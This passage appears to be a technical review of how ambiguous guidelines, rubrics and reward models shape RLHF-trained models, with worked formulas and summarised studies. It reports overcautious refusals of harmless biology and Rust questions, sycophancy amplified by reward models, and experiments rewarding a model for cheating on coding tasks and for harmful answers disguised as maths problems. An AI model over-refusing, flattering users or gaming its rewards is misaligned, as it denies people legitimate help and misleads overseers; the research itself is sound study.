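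$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)}, \qquad t = 1/\beta$$

The tilt strength $t$ measures how hard training pushes the policy towards high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to calculate how much more common a given behaviour becomes. Let $g$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For any prompt,

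$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{t r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{t r}\right]}$$

The left-hand side is the change in how often the behaviour occurs. The covariance on the right is positive if the starting model's responses with the behaviour have a higher average $e^{tr}$ than its responses without it.

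Suppose a humility instruction leads raters to prefer hedged answers to plain ones 70% of the time, in cases where the company would on reflection want a plain answer. This preference adds $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$ to the reward for hedging. Suppose also that the starting model hedges 20% of the time and that hedged and plain answers otherwise earn the same reward. At $t = 2$, $e^{tr}$ is 5.44 for a hedged answer and 1 for a plain one. The average of $e^{tr}$ is $0.2 \times 5.44 + 0.8 = 1.89$, and its covariance with hedging is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 4.44 = 0.71$. The share of hedged answers therefore rises by $0.71/1.89$, or 38 percentage points, to 58%.

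| Tilt strength | Starting model hedges 20% of the time | Starting model hedges 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 2 | 58% | 5% |
| 4 | 88% | 23% |

At strength 4, the policy hedges more often than the raters chose hedging. The lean toward hedging multiplies the starting model's probability of hedging, so it would have no effect if the starting model never hedged.

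Random mistakes are easier to offset. They reduced the gap for accuracy from 2.20 to 1.05, and a developer could nearly restore the original effect by doubling the tilt strength. But this would also double the effect of any systematic bias in the labels.

Shapira and colleagues then asked which kind of bias in the labels gives a behaviour a higher average reward. Only comparisons between a response with the behaviour and one without it matter. The relevant quantity is the log-odds that raters prefer the response with the behaviour, averaged over such pairs of responses from the starting model. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the behaviour has a higher average reward whenever the average log-odds are positive, and weak training then makes it more common. If the formula fits only roughly, the average log-odds have to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the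 misfit.

Raw win rates can therefore be misleading. Suppose hedging wins 60 to 40 in 90% of the mixed pairs but loses 99 to 1 in the rest, perhaps because the plain answers there are outstanding. Hedging wins 54% of all mixed comparisons, yet the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$, so plain answers have the higher average reward. Under strong training, a few responses with extremely high rewards can also affect the model's behaviour more than the average reward does.

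Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to sycophantic responses. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that endorsed the mistake received a higher average reward.

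The researchers then applied best-of-N to another model's responses. On questions where the reward model favoured agreement, choosing from more candidates made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user. On the other questions, it made agreement less likely. This confirms that the reward model's preference carries over from one model's responses to another's. However, the reward models favoured the correction on most questions. The researchers also measured preferences only in the reward models, not in the labels used to train them, so the experiments don't show that raters caused the preference for agreement.

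A company that knows about a bias in the reward can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that stops a behaviour from becoming more common. In the hedging example, it takes exactly 0.85 points off every hedged answer. To apply the correction, the company needs a reliable way to detect the behaviour and to identify the prompts where the behaviour is wrong. Penalising hedging everywhere would create a new value error, because it would also discourage hedging where it is appropriate.

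### Do policies copy their reward models?

There is good evidence that what raters know and read affects the reward model. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three sets of comparisons, with a different amount of help for each, and trained a reward model on each set of labels. Before this training, the model averaged 71.0 on a group of public benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised that average by 0.4 points. When annotators also saw notes on each comparison, including a short guideline written for that pair, the gain was 1.1 points. With a full written protocol and tools such as search engines, it was 3.2 points. The last step changed both the instructions and the tools, so the additional gain can't be attributed to the protocol alone.

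Buyl and colleagues compared the raters' ranking of the 21 principles with those of reward models and policies trained on the same data. The percentages below are the share of pairs of principles that a model put in the opposite order to the raters. Identical rankings would score 0%, and unrelated rankings would average 50%.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
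| Mistral-7B reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B policy before reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B policy after | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B policy before | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B policy after | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models learned most of the raters' priorities. They also contradicted a consensus of the principles slightly less often than the raters did (about 22% versus 28.9% on HH-RLHF), as expected if training averaged out some random mistakes. The policies hardly changed, and their small shifts away from the raters' ranking were within the margin of error.

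This is only weak evidence that a fault in the labels stops at the reward model, because Buyl and colleagues asked the policies which of two responses was better, whereas reinforcement learning had trained them to write responses. A policy could learn to write fewer cruel answers without getting any better at comparing two answers by someone else. The Llama policy chose against the consensus on HH-RLHF about two thirds of the time, both before and after training, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it couldn't do the comparison task properly.

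Liu and colleagues found a clearer connection when they looked at what policies wrote. They trained two language models by reinforcement learning with four reward models, and scored the results on four tests of chat ability.

| Reward model used | Its own benchmark average | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
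| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New Skywork model, Qwen 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New Skywork model, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better policies in both cases, and the weakest reward model made the Llama policy worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. These tests measure general quality, so they don't show that a policy would pick up one particular bad rule, but they make it unlikely that policies ignore differences between reward models.

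### When an AI grader applies the rules itself

Some developers skip the comparisons and have an AI grader score each response against a written rubric during reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with its rule-based rewards. Any error in the rubric then becomes an error in the reward. Suppose a rubric awards one point for citing at least three sources, and 20% of the starting model's answers do so. At tilt strength 2, with everything else equal, that share rises to 65%. Answers earn the point even when the extra sources are padding, including kinds of padding that the policy learns during training.

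Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show in *It's Just a Small Weapon* how readily a written rule can affect a model's behaviour. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. Three of its rules concerned harm, honesty and cheating on evaluations. The other two, included because they were easy to measure, were to prefer six listed cheeses and to favour America. Training included documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning with an AI grader that scored answers against the constitution. Afterwards, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which it had rarely done before. The experiment doesn't separate the grader's effect from that of the earlier stages.

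The researchers then rewarded the model for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewrote harmful requests as maths problems. An AI grader rewarded full answers to these but penalised answers to the same requests in plain form, much as a rubric might if its rule about harm failed to cover one format. Without constitution training, the share of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. Models that had learned the constitution changed more slowly but reached about the same level after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the figure to 65%. Good rules elsewhere in a rubric may therefore slow the effect of a bad one without cancelling it.

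Khursheed and colleagues also tried reminding the models of their constitution, either in the prompt or at the start of their reasoning. Neither brought harmful answers back near their original level. A company that corrects its rubric after training should therefore expect to retrain the model as well.

The misbehaviour spread only partly beyond what the grader had rewarded. Harmful answers became somewhat more common when requests were in the form of code, but barely more common for fictional scenes or plain requests. The result for plain requests is weak evidence, because training had penalised harmful answers to them. In a separate test where the models acted as agents, all of them took harmful actions more often than before. The model without constitution training also lied more on a test of honesty. Extreme misalignment across unrelated topics stayed near zero.

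In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Without constitution training, cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding tasks, but only slightly on unrelated text tasks. An auditor who suspects a faulty rubric should therefore look first at the behaviour it rewards, then test similar formats and agent tasks. The experiments used one fairly small model and rewarded obvious misbehaviour, so they don't show how far a subtler error would spread.

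An AI grader can also be wrong when its rubric is sound. Liu and colleagues gave AI graders almost the same guideline as their human annotators. Working alone, the graders matched verified human labels on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar comparisons that people had already labelled, they matched on 93% and 84%.

Opinions in the prompt can also sway a grader. Wu had 13 language models choose between two responses, then told them the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched its choice in 91% of cases. Most of these models are more than a year old, but a company should still check its graders' prompts for any hint of the answer it expects.

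### Other causes of the same behaviour

Even if a guideline contains a fault and the model's behaviour matches that fault, the behaviour may have another cause. For example, InstructGPT's habit of hedging could come from the instruction to reward humility, but there are several other possible explanations.

A model may already have picked up the habit in pretraining. Buyl and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek ranked the 21 principles in similar ways, generally putting democracy and human rights near the top. The three companies presumably didn't use the same guideline, so similar training text is a plausible explanation. An auditor can test the model from just before preference training. If the model hedged 20% of the time before preference training and 58% after it, preference training accounts for the rise but not for the first 20%.

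Companies can also train models on ratings from ordinary users, who never see the guideline. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed worse behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. They conjecture that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the responses, because people who hold the mistaken belief expressed in a prompt tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. This could apply to hired raters too, since Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the user's side of each conversation and then judged the replies. A company could test the conjecture by giving the same comparisons to people who didn't write the prompts.

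Hedged answers tend to be longer than plain ones, so a general preference for length can look like a preference for humility. In Wu's experiment, the original labels produced a correlation of 0.16 between length and reward, before any were flipped. To check whether length or the humility instruction explains a preference for hedging, an auditor can compare hedged and plain answers of equal length. If the reward gap disappears, the instruction probably wasn't responsible. Style can also have a large effect on reward models. Liu and colleagues tested a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model on a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad answers. It chose correctly 92.1% of the time at the easiest level and only 54.0% at the hardest.

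**Fatigue and strain.** Tired or distressed raters may choose differently from fresh ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that such shifts may not average out, because raters working under the same conditions could all shift in the same direction. Suppose fresh raters prefer an honest correction to a soothing reply 60% of the time, but raters at the end of a long shift prefer it only 30% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the correction wins 45% of comparisons, and the reward model scores the soothing reply 0.2 points higher. The company might mistakenly blame its rule about warmth.

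Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and report no measurements. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with less from preference ranking. Many companies could check their own data, because they often store the time of each label. A bad rule should affect labels equally throughout a shift if the mix of prompts stays the same, whereas any effect of fatigue should grow during the day.

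## Testing the text of a guideline before it is used

Tracing a trained model's behaviour back to one rule is slow and often inconclusive, so companies have good reason to look for faults in a guideline before raters start work. They can do this without training a language model. A company can give the guideline to several readers and check whether they reach the same verdicts. It can also randomly assign raters different versions of the guideline and check whether their labels differ.

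### A panel of readers

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took the first approach and borrowed its central idea from law. Reasonable judges can read the same statute differently, so a rule is ambiguous to the extent that reasonable readers reach different verdicts on the same case. For a case $s$ and a set of rules $C$, let $P_C^s(y)$ be the share of readers who give verdict $y$, such as "complies" or "doesn't comply". He and colleagues measure disagreement by the Shannon entropy of these shares:

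$$D_C(s) = -\sum_{y} P_C^s(y)\,\log_2 P_C^s(y)$$

The entropy is 0 if all readers agree. With two possible verdicts, it is 1 if they split evenly. On a panel of five, a single dissenter gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and reworded them as rules beginning "Your response must". Five open-weight language models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, each judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection, complied with the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models' judgments were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%.

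Some of this disagreement came from how broadly the models read the rules. Without further instructions, all five tended to read rules broadly, some more strongly than others, but most read the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A company that replaces its AI grader with another model may therefore change how its rules are applied, even if their wording stays the same.

He and colleagues then tested whether telling the models how to interpret the rules would reduce disagreement. They wrote 12 strategies based on legal practice, such as keeping to the literal text or following the rule's purpose, and had all five models use the same one. The test covered the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy. But the strategies that helped differed from rule to rule, so one general sentence on interpretation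 in a grader's prompt is unlikely to be enough.

### Rewriting a rule until the readers agree

He and colleagues also automated the rewriting of ambiguous rules. Here they simulated 12 readers by having a single judge model apply each of the 12 strategies in turn. A smaller model received a rule and three conversations that had divided the readers, then proposed ten new wordings. The program kept the wording with the lowest average entropy on a development set and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if a round improved the average by less than 0.01. In a second version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning and also rewarded it for staying close to the original text.

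They tested the new wordings on 5,000 conversations that they had not used for the rewriting.

| Subject of the rule | Original: the response must… | Revised: the response must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery, cruelty | "discourage and oppose" them | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family, property | "respect" them | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
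| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" it | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" them | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" them | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the 12 readers dissented in every conversation, the average would be 0.413. An average of 0.033 corresponds to one dissenter in about 8% of conversations.

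Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the revisions in the table. But the first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe. Under the original rule on torture, one reader may say that the recipe fails because it doesn't oppose torture, while another says that the rule is irrelevant. Under the revised rule, everybody passes the recipe. This removes a pointless dispute, but it also affects conversations that are about torture. If one response condemns torture and another describes it neutrally, the first is better under the original rule, but both may be acceptable under the revised one. Raters would then have no rule for choosing between them.

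Low entropy also doesn't show which verdict the readers agreed on. All 12 might agree that a bread recipe breaks the rule about reducing threats to humanity, because it doesn't prioritise any such action. A company should therefore read some of the verdicts before adopting a new wording. He et al. acknowledge that their method makes judgements more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match the rulemaker's intent. The near-zero figures come from one model following 12 different instructions, so other models or human raters may still disagree about the revised rules.

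### Stress-testing a model specification

Ordinary conversations contain few requests that set one principle against another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write, for each pair, a request that forced a trade-off between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also generated variants in which the user already leans towards one of the two values. After filtering, they had over 300,000 varied requests.

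Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and matched the twelve responses to it. The disagreement on request $x$ among a set of models $M$ is the standard deviation of their scores, for whichever value divides them more:

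$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more in the models' scores as high. One unusual model can be enough to reach that level. For example, if four models score 5 and a fifth scores 1, the standard deviation is 1.6. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

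Models from different companies may disagree simply because their companies want different things, so the researchers used five OpenAI models, which all fall under OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and decided whether each response complied with it. The researchers flagged a response if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

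| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five responses passed | All five were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The researchers grouped requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five responses were flagged for 0.7% of requests in the group with the least disagreement, compared with 9.7% in the group with the most.

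Zhang and colleagues infer that the specification itself is often at fault in these cases. If five models respond in very different ways and none of them passes, perhaps no response could. For example, some requests asked for information that might be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Answering broke a safety principle, and refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions". But five models can also make five different mistakes because a request is difficult, and even in the highest group about 90% of requests had at least one response that passed. The score is therefore most useful for deciding what people should read first. A reviewer who reads 1,000 requests from the highest group will find about 97 candidates for a fault in the text, compared with about 7 in the lowest.

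The judges often disagreed as well. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1%, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%, and their Fleiss's kappa was only 0.42. The main result depends on how the researchers combined the verdicts. If one judge's objection is enough to flag a response, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%.

These disagreements can help the people who write the rules. One user asked an OpenAI model for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the response because everything in it was true, but Claude judged it inaccurate because it left out established theories. OpenAI would have to decide whether its accuracy rule covers omissions. In another case, a model used an invented example to explain how banks assess loans. o3 judged that the response needed a disclaimer about financial advice and Claude didn't, so the rule on regulated advice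 may need to specify when a disclaimer is necessary.

The test also showed that the specification sometimes set only a minimum. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items, all five models refused and passed. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered no alternative. As with Meta's standards for chatbots, raters would need a further rule to choose between these responses.

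### Why readers may agree or disagree for other reasons

Language models learn from much of the same text, so a whole panel may make the same mistake. In a possible example from Zhang and colleagues, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and included a similar example, about a tobacco company, in which the model should help. Whether the refusals violated the specification is debatable, since it also required factual accuracy. But the models behaved alike, so looking only for disagreement between them would have missed the case. Zhang and colleagues found it by also checking the responses against the specification.

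Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the wording. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus. The larger models also refused a question about "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller ones helped. Rewriting a rule about dangerous information might not fix either problem. Zhang and colleagues also name pretraining and other training data as possible causes of differences between companies' models.

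The answers a test allows can also affect its result. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 language models endorsed in the abstract with the choices they made in dilemmas. When the models always had to choose a side, the correlation for one large Llama model was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers. But when models could give such answers to the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A company that makes its readers choose between "complies" and "doesn't comply" may likewise record disagreement where the readers were only unsure. It can let them answer "the text doesn't settle this" and count those answers separately.

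A company can rule out some other causes of disagreement by giving every reader the guideline's text, as Zhang and colleagues did with their judges, and asking which passage they based their verdict on. It can also change the disputed passage and repeat the test. If the disagreement stays the same, the passage probably wasn't the cause.

### Comparing readers with the policy's writers

The best protection against a shared misreading is to compare the panel's labels with those of people who know what the rule was for. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes such a procedure. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for an ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text. GPT-4's labeling and the experts'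 review are repeated until the experts are satisfied. OpenAI said that this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

In OpenAI's version, the experts label the examples "according to the policy", so a clear but wrong rule could pass if the experts and the labeling model both apply it. An expert who first labels the examples without the guideline, by deciding how the model being trained ought to behave, is more likely to notice such a rule. A guideline that experts have adjusted until one model labels a few examples correctly may also work badly with new examples or human raters. The company should set aside some expert labels for a final test, much as He and colleagues did with their 5,000 conversations.

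In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) measured how much such revisions help, using medical abstracts in which experts had marked and classified disease names. New human annotators normally learn by labeling a few texts and remembering the corrections, but a language model needs that knowledge in its prompt. Kim and colleagues argue that the need for training shows that the written guideline is incomplete. They had GPT-4o label five abstracts, compare its answers with the experts', explain the differences and revise the guideline. In another version, a human expert made the revisions using GPT-4o's report.

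| Instructions given to GPT-4o | F1, all categories | F1, names covering several diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Short task description | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Original guideline | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Guideline revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Guideline revised by a human expert | 0.58 | 0.07 |

These scores count an answer as correct only if both the exact words and the category match. The revisions raised the overall score but nearly eliminated correct answers for names that cover several diseases. That category is too rare to affect the overall score much, so a company that revises a guideline should compare results rule by rule.

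Some of GPT-4o's mistakes also reflected conventions that are hard to guess. It often failed to mark "tumor" as a disease, since the word can mean just a mass, but the experts had followed a medical vocabulary that lists it as one. Kim and colleagues add that experts labelling the collection today would probably mark some terms, such as "adenomatous polyposis coli", as genes rather than diseases. Expert labels can go out of date, so when a reader and an expert disagree, the company may need to change the expert's label.

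### Changing only the wording

A panel can't show how much a particular sentence affects the labels of the raters who will do the work. To measure that, a company needs to write two versions of the sentence and randomly assign raters to each. Survey researchers have done this for decades. For example, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Annotation Sensitivity* that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them.

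Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether showing people a definition affected how they judged tweets. They randomly gave 56 people one of two surveys about the same 20 German tweets on refugees. One survey showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other had no definition. People who saw the definition called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech, compared with 40.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. They wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group.

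Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly adjusted their own opinions to the definition. Participants may instead have thought the second question was about Twitter's rules, because the definition described conduct that Twitter prohibits. In either case, the definition nearly doubled the share of tweets that people wanted banned, without consistently improving agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, so a company that measured only agreement would have missed the definition's effect.

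Information about the speaker can also change labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on several well-known hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. When the researchers made annotators aware of a tweet's dialect, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A guideline that doesn't mention dialect may therefore lead raters to penalise ordinary speech. But in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) warn that details about the speaker can also trigger annotators' prejudices. An experiment can show that the information changes the labels, but the company still has to judge which labels are better.

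### Different effects on different raters

The same guideline text can cause more disagreement within one group of raters than within another. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, randomly assigned 1,013 Americans to one of four guidelines for deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. The least demanding guideline accepted any opinionated claim, while the strictest required evidence. The 600 sentences were about cloning and the minimum wage. Under each guideline, every sentence was labelled by a liberal woman, a liberal man, a conservative woman and a conservative man.

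The share of sentences labelled as arguments differed significantly by gender or politics under three of the four guidelines, with conservative men finding the most arguments. The least demanding guideline produced no significant group differences, but it also had low agreement on individual sentences. A company could have chosen that guideline for its even results across groups or rejected it for its low agreement, so the company needs to decide before the test which of the two matters more. The experiment can't show which words caused the differences, because the four guidelines differed in many ways.

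Jakobsen and colleagues also tested a BERT language model that they had trained on about 17,000 sentences with their original labels. Its F1 score against the new labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.72. The choice of guideline changed the score by around 0.1, while the choice of group changed it by at most about 0.04.

### Screens, examples and length

Raters who read the same definitions can still give different labels because of how the screen presents the task. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, with the same definitions and examples in every layout.

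| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice. It also produced the fewest labels of either kind. The researchers suggest that annotators may have done worse in the second half of the last two layouts because they were tired.

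The researchers then trained BERT models on each set of labels. For offensive language, models trained on labels from the other four layouts agreed closely with each other (alpha of 0.86 to 0.90), but less closely with the model trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). However, the models did not do better on test labels from their own layout, so they had not simply learned its peculiarities. A company that tests a new rule should keep the screen the same, because if it changes both, it can't tell which change affected the labels.

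Longer instructions don't always produce better labels. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 annotators from four professional companies and Amazon's crowdsourcing site outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images. The instructions were a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone brought no significant improvement. Adding pictures reduced severe errors (labels that scored zero against the reference) at all five providers, by between 14% and 52%. Most of the improvement came on difficult images.

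In a separate survey, professional annotators had expected both detailed text and pictures to help, but only the pictures did. For preference training, the nearest equivalent to a picture is a worked comparison of two responses. It might help in the same way, but outlining an instrument is very different from comparing responses, and examples can teach raters an irrelevant pattern.

An experiment should also separate the effect of a text's length from that of its content. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) does this by giving participants who judge bias in news articles one of three concepts of bias, in either a short or a long version. The long version adds explanation and examples without changing the concept. Comparing the two versions of one concept shows the effect of length, and comparing different concepts at the same length shows the effect of content. The researchers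 tested AI annotators as well as people, which a company would also need to do if it gave both the same guideline.

### From a wording experiment to a trained policy

None of these wording experiments extended to a trained policy. Jakobsen and colleagues and Kern and colleagues went no further than classifiers, and it is unclear whether anyone has published an experiment that does. Mu and colleagues compared policies, but they changed the judge as well as the text, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

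To test the humility instruction, a company would randomly give half its raters a guideline that includes it and the other half the same guideline without it. Both groups would judge the same comparisons on the same screens. The company would then train a reward model and a policy on each group's labels, keeping everything else the same. It should repeat the training several times because chance also affects the result; Kern and colleagues trained each of their classifiers ten times.

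In the earlier example, raters with the instruction preferred hedged answers 70% of the time, and training at tilt strength 2 raised the policy's share of hedged answers from 20% to 58%. If raters without the instruction prefer hedged answers 55% of the time, the same formula gives a share of 27% after training. The instruction would then shift the labels by 15 percentage points and the policy's behaviour by 31. Testing whether real training follows the formula would require training both policies.

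The number of raters matters more than the number of labels. Suppose 20 raters use each version and judge 100 comparisons each. Someone who likes hedged answers will tend to choose them throughout, so one person's labels partly repeat each other. If the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05, the 2,000 labels for each version contain only as much information as $2000/(1 + 99 \times 0.05) \approx 336$ independent ones, and the measured difference between the versions has a margin of error of about 7 points. If 200 raters judge 10 comparisons each, the number of labels is the same but the margin falls to about 4 points.

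### Asking raters how they read a rule

A wording experiment can show that a sentence changes the labels without showing why. To find the reason, survey researchers use cognitive interviews, in which people say aloud how they understand a question while they answer it. Ross and colleagues did something similar before their experiment. Six of them labelled tweets with low agreement (an alpha of 0.38), so they discussed why they had disagreed and found considerable ambiguity in the existing definitions.

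To test a preference guideline, an interviewer could sit with one rater at a time and show them a rule about "direct" advice, along with two responses to a tenant whose landlord wants them out by Friday. The rater reads the rule aloud, explains it in their own words, and thinks aloud while choosing between the responses. The interviewer then asks what "direct" meant here and what change would have made the losing response win. The interviewer shouldn't explain the rule or react to the answer, because later raters will have only the text.

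Interviewing raters about how they understand a guideline can reveal an ambiguity that the labels hide, because two raters may choose the same response while reading a word such as "direct" in different ways. Individual interviews are better than a group discussion, since people in a group may adopt the first reading they hear.

What raters say in interviews before and during a choice should count for more than the reasons they give afterwards, which choice blindness makes unreliable. Thinking aloud may also make raters more careful than they would be on their fortieth comparison of the day. A dozen interviews can show that two readings exist, but not how common each one is. To find out whether the ambiguity matters, the company can write one version of the rule for each reading and randomly assign raters to the original text or one of the two new versions. If the two new versions produce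 much the same labels, the ambiguity makes little difference on the comparisons tested. If they don't, the company has to choose a reading before it collects training labels.

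## Recovering the rules that labels and reward models follow

Once raters have finished, a company can no longer test wordings on them, but it can infer a rule that would explain the thousands of choices they made and compare it with the written guideline. If raters were told to reward admissions of uncertainty, but answers that admit uncertainty keep losing, the labels don't match the guideline. The company can also infer a rule from a reward model by using the model to score as many test responses as it likes.

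### From labels back to principles

*Constitutional AI* started with written principles and had a language model produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the labels and look for a short list of principles $c$ that would let a language model $M$ reproduce them:

$$\arg\max_{c}\; \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

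Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $p_M(c)$ for the labels the model gives when it follows the list, and $n$ for the largest number of principles allowed. The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads each comparison, including the winner, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
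3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and records whether it favours the winner, the loser or neither.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top $n$.

An auditor would have to lower the 10% threshold. A clause about drug doses might determine the result of only one comparison in a hundred, so the program would drop it even if raters followed it perfectly.

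Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on small artificial datasets whose rules they knew, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the recovered principles often came close to the real ones. They then took human labels from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, and reversed them all. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles, but when given principles inferred from 65 comparisons, it matched 66% of the labels on another 65.

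They tested principles suspected of reflecting biases on about 13,000 comparisons from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. "Select the response that provides a numbered list format" predicted the winner in 62–73% of the comparisons where it applied. Preferring the "overly lengthy" response predicted 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58% of choices in PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena, so users there more often chose the response it disfavoured.

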